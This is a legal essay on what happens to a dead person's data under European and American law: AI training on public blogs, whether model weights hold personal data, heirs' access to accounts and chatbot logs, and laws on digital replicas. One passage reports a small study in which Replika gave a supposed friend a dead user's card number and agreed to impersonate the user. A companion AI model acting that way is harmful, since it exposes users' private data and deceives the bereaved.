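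California's Consumer Privacy Act doesn't mention death. It gives rights to a "consumer", defined as a natural person who lives in the state, and a business could fairly argue that this excludes the dead. Consumers can authorise agents to make requests for them, but an agent's authority normally ends when the consumer dies. American health privacy rules still apply after a patient dies, but they bind hospitals and insurers, not companies that crawl blogs.

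All three laws give the least protection to public material, which is the easiest for AI developers to collect. India's act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, and its example is a woman who blogs. California's law excludes much publicly available information. China's lets companies make reasonable use of information a person has disclosed, unless the person clearly refuses. In all three places, Anna's blog about her illness would get less protection than her shopping history, even though the blog reveals more about her.

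### Does a developer need a legal basis to copy Anna's blog?

Suppose a company's crawler reaches the blog a year after Anna's death. If she lived in Germany, the company needs no legal basis under the GDPR for posts that concern only her. But it does need one for the condolences, her sister's last entry and the post about the gene. Because the company copies whole pages, it will normally need a legal basis for the blog.

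Developers usually rely on legitimate interest, which doesn't require anyone's consent. A company must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted this basis in urgent proceedings when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

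Article 9 of the GDPR also bans the use of health and genetic data unless an exception applies, and one exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. In Denmark, where the GDPR would still cover Anna, this exception would probably defeat a complaint about her diagnosis, since she published it. It wouldn't cover her sister, who published nothing about her own risk. But the Cologne judges held that when sensitive facts about a third person appear in somebody else's post, the ban takes effect only once that person asks for them to be removed. On that reasoning, the ban would protect Anna's sister only after she found out that the company had the blog and asked it to remove the information about her.

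If the crawler collected Anna's data while she was alive, the company needed a legal basis for that too. In Germany, her death ends her rights over later use of the data, but it doesn't make an earlier unlawful collection lawful. Crawls rarely record who was alive at the time, so it could be hard to work out which rule applied to which page.

EU legislators may soon write legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. The Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states' governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). Their version would allow companies to develop and run AI systems using personal data on this basis, without consent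 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many companies already do this, but the legal ground for it has been disputed.

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with national governments. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that campaigners call the proposal a blanket permission and that parliamentary groups were still far apart in early October. The Commission's original text did not extend the GDPR to the dead, but it gave people an unconditional right to object to AI training. In most of Europe, that right would not help Anna unless she had used it before she died.

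### Can her heirs object?

In France, Anna's heirs can oppose the continued use of her data, provided she left no instructions to the contrary. This right is not limited to social media or to companies she dealt with, so it should cover a training set. When a living person objects under the GDPR, a company can carry on if it has compelling grounds that outweigh the objection, but Article 85 of the French law is unclear on whether a company can do the same when heirs object. Italian relatives could use the GDPR's right to object, and Spanish relatives could ask for erasure.

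A German sister can object only to the use of data about herself. She might get the company to remove the mention of the gene, her own post and her half of any published messages, but it could keep the rest of Anna's account of dying.

National rules also differ in which companies they cover. Denmark's act covers companies established in Denmark, and companies outside the EU that offer services to people in Denmark or monitor them. Meta, Google and OpenAI all run their European business from Dublin, so they may escape the ten-year rule and face only the Irish duty to keep data secure. France applies its national additions whenever the person concerned lives in France, wherever the company is. A court would first have to accept that this rule covers someone who lived in France until she died, but any other reading would leave Article 85 with little force against foreign platforms.

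A successful objection would require the company to stop using its stored copy of the blog, including for future models. Whether it also affects a model already trained on the blog depends on whether that model contains personal data.

### Do model weights hold personal data?

The Hamburg data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. Before training, software splits text into tokens, short fragments that are often smaller than a word, and the weights record statistical relationships between them. The commissioner argued that no part of the model is a record about a person named Anna, as a database row would be, and that fragments such as "An" and "na" carry no information about anyone until a prompt causes the model to combine them. Someone may be able to extract training text, but the commissioner thought this generally took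 too much effort for the weights to count as personal data.

This view has three consequences. Storing a model or passing it to another company falls outside the GDPR. People can use their rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but they can't demand changes to the model's weights. If a developer broke the law during training, a business that later uses the model isn't affected.

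The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous, but only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify people in the training data or obtain their data from it through queries. Both tests take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including deliberate attacks.

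The board expects developers who claim that a model is anonymous to be able to show how they chose and filtered the training data, what they did to limit memorisation, and how the model performed when testers tried to extract text from it. If the documents don't support the claim, an authority may conclude that the company has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. A company that takes over somebody else's model should also check whether the developer trained it unlawfully.

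Much of the disagreement is about what it means to store something. Hamburg looked for Anna's details inside the file and found only numbers, while the board asked what people can get out of the file. The board's approach seems better, because compressed and encrypted files also contain no readable sentences, and compressing Anna's hospital notes would not make them anonymous. Hamburg's argument is stronger for the great majority of training documents, because a model may have learned grammar and general facts from them without keeping any recoverable trace of them. Experiments on memorisation are needed to find out which of Anna's records would leave such a trace.

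In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency. It held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that has the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A developer could use this to defend a model whose output nobody can connect to a real person, but it would be of little use if the output included Anna's sister's name. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Commission wanted to use the Omnibus to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the member states' governments chose to keep the existing one.

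Two copyright judgments from November 2025 addressed whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on, though neither court had to apply the GDPR. The High Court in London decided that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had led OpenAI's model to output the lyrics, and the judges concluded that its weights contained them, even if only as probabilities spread across many numbers.

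These first-instance decisions conflict less than the headlines suggested. Getty argued only that a model made by copying its pictures was itself an unlawful copy, not that the weights contained them. The German music rights society GEMA, which sued OpenAI, could show the judges the actual lyrics in the model's output. For a family, a prompt that reliably reproduces a passage from the blog would therefore be much better evidence than proof that the blog was in the training set.

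Since January 2025, California's statutory definition of personal information has included AI systems that can output such information. This is close to the European board's test, although the state still excludes public information.

Neither European view gives Anna herself much protection in a country without a post-mortem rule. The board says, for example, that a model tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate them is not anonymous. But if the voice is a dead German woman's, the GDPR does not cover the recordings or the model made from them. If a model reproduced Anna's whole illness blog, it would contain personal data only where the blog concerned living people. An order under the GDPR could apply to the condolences and the information about her sister's gene, but not to Anna's account of her own death. In France or Italy, the board's view would also matter to her heirs, because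 they could try to object to the model as well as the stored blog. The developer would then have no easy way to change the model's weights in response.

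## Who inherits a dead person's accounts, writings and chatbot histories?

Under German inheritance law, Anna's sister may inherit nearly all of Anna's data, even though German data protection law gives her no control over it. The inheritance approach passes accounts and files to the heirs along with physical belongings, and the heirs may read them. This helps a family find a bank statement or holiday photographs, but it could also reveal things Anna kept from them and things her friends told her in confidence.

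Heirs have always been able to read old letters. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his diaries and letters unread, but Brod published them. An email account, however, keeps both sides of an exchange, often for years and in searchable form, whereas few people kept copies of the letters they sent.

### A marine's emails

Justin Ellsworth, an American marine, died in Iraq in November 2004. His father asked Yahoo for the emails in his account, and Yahoo refused, citing terms of use that it said protected its customers' privacy. A probate judge in Michigan ruled on the dispute in April 2005. According to CNIL, the judge let Yahoo withhold the login details but ordered it to give the family a copy of the account's contents. Yahoo sent a CD-ROM and, after the family complained again, a paper printout.

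This compromise protected Yahoo's control of the account more than Justin's privacy, because a copy of an email reveals as much as the original. Nobody could show what Justin would have wanted, and the people who had written to him had no part in the case. About 20 American states later passed laws that gave heirs access by default.

### How American law ranks a dead person's wishes

The Uniform Law Commission, a private body that drafts model laws for the states, began trying to harmonise these rules in 2012. Google and Facebook backed a rival bill that would have denied heirs access by default. The eventual compromise was the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act of 2015, which most states have enacted. It deals with requests from a personal representative, the executor or administrator who legally acts for a dead person's estate. The Act defines a digital asset as an electronic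 record in which someone has "a right or interest" (quoted in Otero Crespo, *Post-Mortem Data Protection and Succession in Digital Assets under Spanish Law*). Anna's emails, stored photographs and electronic bank statements qualify, but the money in her online bank account doesn't.

The act gives priority to any choice Anna made in an online tool, a setting where the company lets users say who should receive their data. A will or similar document comes next, and the company's terms of service apply only if she used neither. Suppose Anna named her partner in a Google setting, then separated from him and left everything to her sister in a will. If she forgot to change the setting, the former partner gets the data.

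Most people leave no instructions, so the default rule matters more than the ranking. The act separates the content of messages from a catalogue of them, which lists the people Anna corresponded with, their addresses, and the dates and times. Her representative gets the catalogue unless she prohibited it, but can have the content only if she consented or a court orders it. This protects her far better than the Ellsworth ruling would have, though a catalogue can still reveal a good deal, such as forty messages to a genetics clinic or nightly messages to a man her family has never heard of.

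The stricter rule for content reflects a federal law of 1986, the Stored Communications Act, which forbids email companies to disclose users' messages without lawful consent. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts considered whether somebody else can give that consent after the user dies. John Ajemian had died in a bicycle accident in 2006, aged 43 and without a will. His brother and sister, as his personal representatives, wanted the emails in his Yahoo account. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Ajemian v. Yahoo!, Inc*, the judges held that personal representatives may consent on a dead person's behalf. But they held only that the federal act permits Yahoo to hand over the emails. They left open whether Yahoo's terms of service allowed it to refuse, and the family still did not have the emails when the court ruled.

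### The girl on the Berlin underground

In Germany, silence has the opposite effect. In 2012, an underground train in Berlin hit and killed a fifteen-year-old girl. Her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to find out whether she had killed herself, partly because the train driver was seeking compensation. Her mother had the password, but Facebook had already turned the account into a memorial page, which nobody could log in to.

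An appeal court in Berlin sided with Facebook in 2017 because it thought the secrecy of telecommunications protected the people who had exchanged messages with the girl. The Federal Court of Justice reversed that decision on 12 July 2018. It relied on universal succession, the principle that a dead person's property, debts and contracts pass to the heirs as a whole. The girl's contract with Facebook was part of her estate, so her parents took her place in it.

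Facebook argued that private messages were too personal to inherit. The judges answered that diaries and letters pass to heirs under German law, however intimate they are, and saw no reason to treat messages stored on a server differently. They reasoned that people send a message to an account and can never be sure who will read it. In their view, an heir who takes over the account is not an outsider to the conversation, so telecommunications secrecy does not prevent the heir from reading the messages. They also found that the GDPR did not prevent access, because the parents' interests outweighed those of the living correspondents.

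The comparison with letters is persuasive for the girl's own writing but less persuasive for her friends' messages. A teenager who confides in a friend takes the risk that the friend will gossip or show the message to someone else, but that seems different from agreeing that the friend's parents may one day read everything. However, these parents had about as strong a reason to look as anyone could have, and a rule that always put the correspondents' privacy first would have left them without an answer.

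Facebook then gave the parents a USB stick with a PDF of more than 14,000 pages. A copy had been enough in Michigan, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 27 August 2020 (CNIL dates the decision to September) that this one was not. Facebook had to let the parents enter the account and look around it as their daughter could have done, but not post from it.

In Germany, heirs therefore get access to an account unless its owner arranged otherwise, for instance by instructing an executor to delete it unread. In American states with the uniform act, the owner must have taken some step to give them access. Hardly anyone plans for this, according to surveys and legal scholars, so the American default better protects privacy after death, while the German one helps bereaved families more.

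### Heirs who want different things

France falls between the two. CNIL reports that when parliament debated the issue in 2016, French notaries favoured inheritance, while others wanted to extend the dead person's own rights. If someone leaves no instructions, the heirs may see data they need to settle the estate and may receive files that resemble family mementoes. Anna's sister would get the photographs and bank statements, but it is less clear that she would get the messages Anna exchanged with someone else.

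Inheritance law usually identifies the heirs clearly, but Spain's data protection act also gives rights to relatives and doesn't rank them. Otero Crespo points out that one relative could ask a company to correct a record while another asks it to erase it, and the act has no rule for deciding whose request prevails. She suggests using the list of relatives in a 1982 law on the honour of the dead, which covers spouses, descendants, ascendants and siblings. That would reduce the number of relatives who could make requests, but two siblings could still disagree. The European Law Institute's project covers both digital assets and what it calls digital remains, and any common European rules would have to deal with this overlap.

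Contracts are another obstacle. Otero Crespo notes that many things people think of as their digital possessions are licences to use a service, and that the terms often restrict what heirs can see. She says consumer law might treat some of these terms as unfair.

Van Kempen and colleagues propose letting users choose whether their heirs delete their data, receive it, or receive only the money it earns. The last option would let heirs benefit from the data without reading it, which would suit a novelist with embarrassing notebooks. For most people the sums would be tiny, since one person's messages add very little to a model trained on billions of pages.

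### Who owns the words?

The right to copy Anna's blog is separate from access to it. Anna owned the copyright in her posts as soon as she wrote them, and it passes to her heirs. In the EU, Britain and the United States, copyright in recent writing generally lasts for seventy years after the author's death, so if Anna died in 2026 it would expire at the end of 2096. Her heirs also decide who may print her letters, even if her sister owns the paper they are written on. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so a friend who photographed Anna in the hospice controls that picture. Readers who left condolences own the copyright in what they wrote.

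Unlike a survivor's claim, copyright lets an estate act without proving that anybody is distressed, and it doesn't lapse when the survivors die.

The Munich judgment against OpenAI over song lyrics shows what an estate might win. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the judges treated making a training set as permitted copying under Germany's exception for text and data mining. They refused to extend the exception to lyrics that the model had memorised, and counted both the memorised text in the model and the text in its answers as reproductions. The court granted an injunction, damages and a right to information, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The information could be valuable to a family, which otherwise has little chance of learning how a company used a dead relative's blog.

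According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the injunction forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany, and the case is pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. If the ruling stands, Anna's heirs could ask for the same kind of order. But they would find it harder to get a recognisable passage out of the model, because her blog appears on far fewer websites than the lyrics of a famous song.

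British law currently offers heirs less. During its case against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its main complaint, which was about training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its complaint about the generator's output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. It lost its remaining copyright claim, which was about the model itself, and received permission to appeal in December 2025. An estate in London would therefore have trouble winning a claim over a model trained abroad, even if it could prove that the dead person's blog was in the training data. In the United States, the heirs would have to register the copyright in an American blog before suing, and the company could plead fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission.

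Copyright protects wording, not facts, so it is poorly suited to protecting privacy. Anna's heirs could object if a model reproduced her locked post about her degree, but not if it only revealed that she never finished the degree, which is what she wanted to hide. Misquotation may also be difficult to stop. The Munich court dismissed a claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. The right to block copying also lets heirs license it, so Anna's sister could sell the blog to a company as training data, regardless of what Anna would have wanted.

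### What the companies let relatives do

A family usually starts with the company's own rules. Van Kempen and colleagues reviewed the rules of five large platforms in 2025, and the table adds OpenAI's from its current help page, *Deleting your ChatGPT account*.

| Company | What survivors can do | What they can't do, or need a court for |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Ask for deletion, for any funds, or for data, as a close relative or representative | Google decides whether the request is valid |
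| Apple | See selected iCloud data, if the user named them as a contact and they have the access key and a death certificate | See stored passwords or payment details |
| Microsoft | Ask for data with a court order or subpoena | See anything without one |
| X | Have the account deactivated | See its contents |
| Meta | Manage a memorial page, if the user named them, and download shared content if allowed | Log in or read messages |
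| OpenAI | Stop charges and ask for deletion | The help page describes no way to obtain the chats |

The first five sets of rules were developed around email, files and social media, and they apply to a whole account at a time. This works poorly for a year of conversations about dying, because Anna might happily have left her sister the chats in which she planned her funeral but not those in which she worked out how to tell her sister about the gene.

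OpenAI lets relatives ask for help even if they can't get into the dead person's email, and it reviews requests to delete an account separately from complaints about charges. None of its listed help pages on account management covers access for heirs. Erasing Anna's chats therefore looks easier than reading them. This protects her secrets, but deletion is permanent, so a relative who acts quickly could destroy chats that others in the family wanted to keep.

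ChatGPT lets adults nominate a trusted contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company may alert this person if its systems and reviewers detect that a living user is in serious danger. The alert doesn't include any of the conversation, according to *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, a report by the German technology site heise. If Anna had named her sister as her trusted contact, her sister still would not have received Anna's chats.

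A survivor might also want to stop ChatGPT from talking about Anna. The person concerned or "a legally authorised representative" can ask OpenAI to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. An executor could argue that this wording covers the dead, but OpenAI would still have to agree.

If nobody tells the company that Anna has died, her choice about training presumably stays in force. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, keeps users' data for up to five years if they allow training. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI will start training on your data soon*, Anthropic doesn't train on chats that a user has deleted. But a sister who finds the account six months after the funeral may delete some chats only after they have been used for training.

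Smaller companies have vaguer policies. Van Kempen and colleagues found that Character.AI lets users request the deletion of their chats but may keep some data for legal or safety reasons, with no clear timetable. Finch, a wellbeing app, accepts deletion requests but can go on using aggregated data that no longer identifies anyone. The researchers reviewed privacy policies, and nobody has yet checked whether the companies follow them for dead users.

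### Six questions for two chatbots

van Kempen and colleagues also asked the chatbots themselves. They set up six accounts, three with ChatGPT and three with Replika, and gave each one an invented person's name, age, country, hobbies and credit card number. They waited a day. Then, as the account holder, they asked what would happen to the chats after death, how the company would verify a death, and whether the account could go to the user's children. Posing next as a friend of the now dead user, they asked the chatbot to delete the history, to reveal the user's age and card number, and to pretend to be the dead person.

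ChatGPT referred deletion and transfer requests to the company, withheld the personal details and refused to impersonate the dead user. It said, though, that someone with access to the account could have the history or memory deleted without proving that the user was dead. Replika also referred formal requests to customer support, and said it had no automatic deletion and no reliable way to verify a death. But it disclosed the personal and financial details and agreed to impersonate the dead user.

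The difference is striking, but the test was very small, and the researchers call it preliminary. They don't report how often each chatbot gave each answer or whether rewording the questions changed the result. The "friend" was already logged in to the account and could presumably have scrolled up to find the card number, so Replika's disclosure was a smaller breach than it sounds. A chatbot's answer is also weak evidence about company procedure, since a model can be wrong about what its developer does with deleted data. The impersonation result doesn't have this problem, because the researchers observed the behavior they were worried about. It shows that in 2025 at least one popular companion app would imitate a dead user for someone who claimed to be a friend.

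### Dead users' chats in court

Lawsuits against OpenAI have begun to determine who sees a dead user's conversations, mostly without reference to inheritance. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself, found his chats on their own, according to SFGATE's *California parents find grim ChatGPT logs after son's suicide*, and sued the company. In November 2025, OpenAI used the same chats in its defence, arguing that his full history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

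Other families don't have the chats. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut after long conversations with ChatGPT that, according to her estate, fed his delusions about her. Some of the conversations were public, but her estate alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI declined to provide the full history (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate is also suing, and a federal judge let its case go ahead in April 2026, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). Under the inheritance approach, Soelberg's estate has the better claim to the chats because the account was his. Adams's estate can only seek them as evidence, although many are about her.

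A California ruling of 3 December 2026 went further and made a dead user's chats public. The user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 and then herself. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the logs kept secret, and that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered them to be released on 8 December.

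American courts presume that the public may see court records, and Judge Corley found no compelling reason to depart from this, especially as the press had already reported many of the chats. She withheld only material such as advice on making weapons and explosives. The plaintiffs had also asked her to black out possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused because a central issue in the case was how ChatGPT answered a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

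OpenAI had mentioned British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge observed that nobody from the province had claimed a privacy interest in the logs. So only OpenAI, which the chats might embarrass, argued for the dead user's privacy. The public interest in these logs is very strong, and a relative's objection might well have failed. But the same reasoning would be troubling if the user had harmed nobody and had no one left to object.

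Judge Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Two surveillance law specialists, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, argue that it should. According to a summary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026), they reason that the act protects the contents of electronic communications even when there is no second person in the conversation, so it covers a prompt typed into a chatbot. Corley's finding leaves room for another court to agree with them.

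The answer would matter to many families who never sue, because the uniform act's stricter rule for content borrows its categories from the federal one. If a prompt is a protected communication, Anna's representative would need Anna's consent or a court order to read her chats. If it isn't, the chats, including her questions about pain relief, are probably ordinary digital assets, like photographs in cloud storage. The company would then have to hand them over on request unless Anna had prohibited it, so they would have less protection from her family than her emails.

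## When can a digital replica of a dead person be stopped?

A stranger would need only a photograph and a short recording from the public blog to make a video in which Anna seems to speak. Inheriting Anna's accounts would not help her sister stop this. Such a video is a digital replica, a realistic computer-made imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. In the United States, families mostly rely on the right of publicity, which covers commercial uses. This right is largely a matter of state law, and states differ on whether it continues after death.

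Bela Lugosi played Dracula in 1931, and his widow and son later sued Universal Pictures for licensing Dracula merchandise with his face on it. California's supreme court held in 1979 that Lugosi's right to profit from his face had died with him, but legislators later created a right for heirs by statute. Georgia's supreme court recognized such a right without a statute in 1982, after a company sold plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr. It held that heirs inherit the right even if the dead person never made money from being famous.

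In states that recognise the right of publicity after death, it lasts from 10 to 100 years, according to MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026). Several legislatures have considered longer terms this year, and some bills would extend terms of 10 or 20 years to as many as 100.

### Three state laws

| | California | New York | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|
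| Whose identity | People whose identity had commercial value when they died, or because they died | People whose identity had commercial value, if they lived in the state and died on or after 29 May 2021 | Everyone's |
| Term after death | 70 years | 40 years | 10 years, then for as long as the heirs keep using it commercially |
| Must heirs register? | Yes, before they can claim damages | Yes, except over performers' digital replicas | No |

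For decades, California's statute covered only merchandise and advertising, and it exempted films, books and songs. Heirs could still sue if a film scene portraying a dead star amounted to an advertisement for a product, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the latest amendment.

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024), which the governor approved on 17 September 2024, amended the law to narrow its exemption for digital replicas. Wolff's *California Expands Its Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law* explains that anyone who makes or distributes a replica of a dead personality in an "expressive audiovisual work or sound recording" without the rights holder's consent now owes the greater of $10,000 or the actual damages. The statute still exempts news, scholarship, satire and parody. It also exempts documentaries and biographical works, even partly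 fictional ones, unless they deliberately pass the replica off as a genuine recording. A studio therefore needs permission to cast a computer-made Humphrey Bogart in a new thriller, but a documentary probably doesn't need permission to have an imitation of his voice read his real letters, if it tells the audience that the voice is an imitation.

Anna would struggle to qualify in California. The California Assembly's analysis describes a dead "personality" as somebody whose likeness had commercial value at death. The statute also covers people whose likeness gained commercial value because of their death, so a private person whose murder made national news might qualify, but a blogger with a few hundred readers probably wouldn't. Even if Anna qualified, her sister might not inherit the right. Unless Anna passed it on by will or contract, it goes to her spouse, children or grandchildren, or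 to her parents if none of those relatives survives her. If her parents are dead too, the right ends, because siblings are not on the list.

New York had no post-mortem right of publicity until 2021, and the new law excluded everyone who was already dead. In *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, Ochoa called this a hidden catch, because the exclusion is in a part of the bill that never entered the state's code. LexBlog points out that the law also makes nobody liable for using a dead personality's identity before the heirs register, so the days just after a death, when public interest is often highest, may be unprotected.

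New York's law gives performers more protection. It originally let their heirs object to a digital replica in a scripted work or a live musical performance, but only if the public was likely to think they had authorised it. New York enacted changes on 11 December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08391* (2025). The changes widen the definition of a digital replica and seem to make authorisation matter more than deception.

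The New York State Senate's text of the bill also changes who counts as a "deceased performer". The term used to cover any "natural person" who had acted, sung, danced or played an instrument for a living. The bill replaces "natural person" with "personality", a term that requires commercial value. The heirs of an unknown wedding singer may now have to show that somebody would pay for her voice, though her old invoices might be enough proof.

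Whether a replica can be stopped can depend heavily on where the person lived. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that Marilyn Monroe's successors could not rely on California law, because her executors had earlier maintained that her home was in New York when she died in 1962. At the time of the ruling, New York recognised no right of publicity after death.

Tennessee's law comes closest to protecting Anna. The ELVIS Act of 2024 gives everybody a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, whether or not they ever earned anything from them. It covers simulated voices and makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. Heirs keep the right for ten years after the death, then lose it if they go two years without using it commercially. Elvis Presley's estate can keep the right by selling souvenirs,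 but Anna's sister would lose it because she has nothing to sell. Washington State avoids this problem by protecting private people for a flat ten years and people with a commercially valuable identity for 75.

### What NO FAKES would add

Congress has been considering a national right over digital replicas since 2023. The Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591) is the fourth version, counting an early discussion draft. It would give each person, defined as "a human being, living or dead", the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. Nobody would have to prove that the voice or likeness has commercial value. After death the right would pass by will or under the ordinary inheritance rules, so in most states a sister could inherit it if Anna left no spouse, children or parents.

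If the bill had been in force when Anna died in 2026, the right to control digital replicas of her would have lasted until 2036. Her sister could then extend it by five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, but only by swearing to the Copyright Office that she had made authorised public use of Anna's voice or likeness in the previous two years. Having a recording on sale would count, which makes renewal easy for a singer's estate. A family that wants nobody to imitate Anna would have no such use to report, so it could not renew. This is a strange result for a privacy measure, although it spares filmmakers and historians from tracing the heirs of forgotten people.

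The right would cover people who died before the law was passed. For those dead ten years or more, the heirs would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect and show public use in the two years before it was passed.

The bill targets anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public or offers a product designed mainly to imitate particular people without permission. A general video generator would not count as such a product, and its maker would not be liable just because users made replicas with it. A sister who made a replica of Anna and kept it to herself would not be liable either.

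Suppose, though, that somebody uploads a fake video of Anna to a video-sharing site. Her sister would send the site's registered agent a signed notice identifying Anna and the video, and stating in good faith that nobody authorised it and that no exemption applies. The site would have to take the video down as soon as feasible and remove later uploads that match it. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes the most significant change from earlier drafts, a procedure for the uploader to object. The uploader would have to sign a statement under penalty of perjury in front of a notary. The site could restore the video after at least 14 days, unless the sister sues. Either side would owe at least $25,000 for a knowing misrepresentation.

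The exemptions resemble California's but also protect nonprofit libraries and archives, and universities acting without a commercial purpose. Labelling the video as AI-generated would not be a defence.

The federal bill would preserve state claims over digital replicas if those claims existed on 2 January 2025. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, gives the ELVIS Act as an example of a state law that would remain. New York's December 2025 amendments came after that date, so the federal law might override them for expressive works. It could also override the longer terms that states are now debating.

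### Who wants the bill, and who doesn't

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Senator Blackburn's office called the vote unanimous in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), but Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that four senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, voiced concerns, mostly about free speech.

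On 30 September, Marsha Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, says Cruz blocked it and questioned whether the bill could apply to satire from sites like The Onion or the AI videos that President Trump shares. Chris Coons, the bill's sponsor, replied that it had already been through hearings and committee revisions and was the most "ready-to-go" AI bill there was.

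Coons mainly argues that people should decide how others use their voice and face, especially now that software can show them saying things they never said. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures in support, and the record industry, YouTube and TikTok also back the bill. Coons's argument is strongest for the living, because the dead can't decide anything. After a person dies, the bill lets whoever holds the right decide, without requiring them to follow the dead person's wishes, so an heir could license a replica that Anna would have hated.

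The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, signed a letter against the bill with nine other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union. EFF expects platforms to remove material before checking whether it is lawful, because they could be punished for leaving a replica up but not for removing a lawful parody. It says a platform that guesses wrong faces penalties of up to $750,000 per work, but the bill reserves that maximum for platforms that have made no good-faith effort to comply. For the others, the fixed penalty is $25,000, and a platform that reasonably believed the material wasn't a replica would owe only actual damages. EFF is still right that removal would be the safe choice in difficult cases, because that last protection doesn't cover a reasonable belief that a replica was satire or news.

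EFF also warns that people could sign away the rights to their own faces, for example when a background actor accepts a broad release on a film set. The bill gives living people some protection by requiring a licence to be written and signed, describe the intended uses in reasonable detail, and end within ten years. After death, the ten-year limit no longer applies. Heirs could sell the right outright, and an authorised replica could stay in use after its licence expired if that was consistent with the licence's terms.

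The free-market Cato Institute (2026) objects that the bill turns a right held mostly by celebrities into one that everybody has and passes on to their heirs for up to 70 years. For anyone worried about Anna, that is the bill's main attraction, but it would also give a novelist's fan or an amateur historian many more heirs to worry about, most of them impossible to find.

### Dignity in the German courts

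In civil-law countries, the counterpart is the personality right, which protects dignity and reputation as well as commercial value. The leading German case concerned *Mephisto*, a novel Klaus Mann wrote in exile in 1936 about an actor who advances his career by ingratiating himself with the Nazis. Readers recognised the character as Gustaf Gründgens, who had once been married to Mann's sister. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son sued a West German publisher and won a ban on the book.

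The Federal Constitutional Court let the ban stand in 1971. It held that a person's general right to develop their personality ends at death, since only a living person can exercise it. The state's duty to protect human dignity continues, the court held, but the protection weakens as memories of the person fade. The judges split three to three over whether the lower courts had given enough weight to artistic freedom, and the tie meant the publisher lost. Another publisher released the novel in West Germany in 1981, and it became a bestseller.

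Germany's Federal Court of Justice first allowed heirs to claim damages in 1999, when it ruled that the commercial side of the personality right passes to them. Marlene Dietrich's daughter had sued the producer of a musical about her mother's life, who had licensed Dietrich's name and picture for merchandise and a special-edition car. Heirs may use this commercial right only in keeping with the dead person's expressed or presumed wishes, a safeguard that NO FAKES lacks. In 2006, in a dispute over an internet address containing the actor Klaus Kinski's name, the same court limited the commercial right to ten years after death, partly so that the public could freely discuss famous people's lives and work. The protection of dignity has no fixed time limit, but a violation normally entitles the family to an injunction, not money.

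The threshold for violating a dead person's dignity is high. A pornographic replica of Anna would surely meet it. One that recommended a treatment she had regretted might not, unless it grossly distorted how people saw her.

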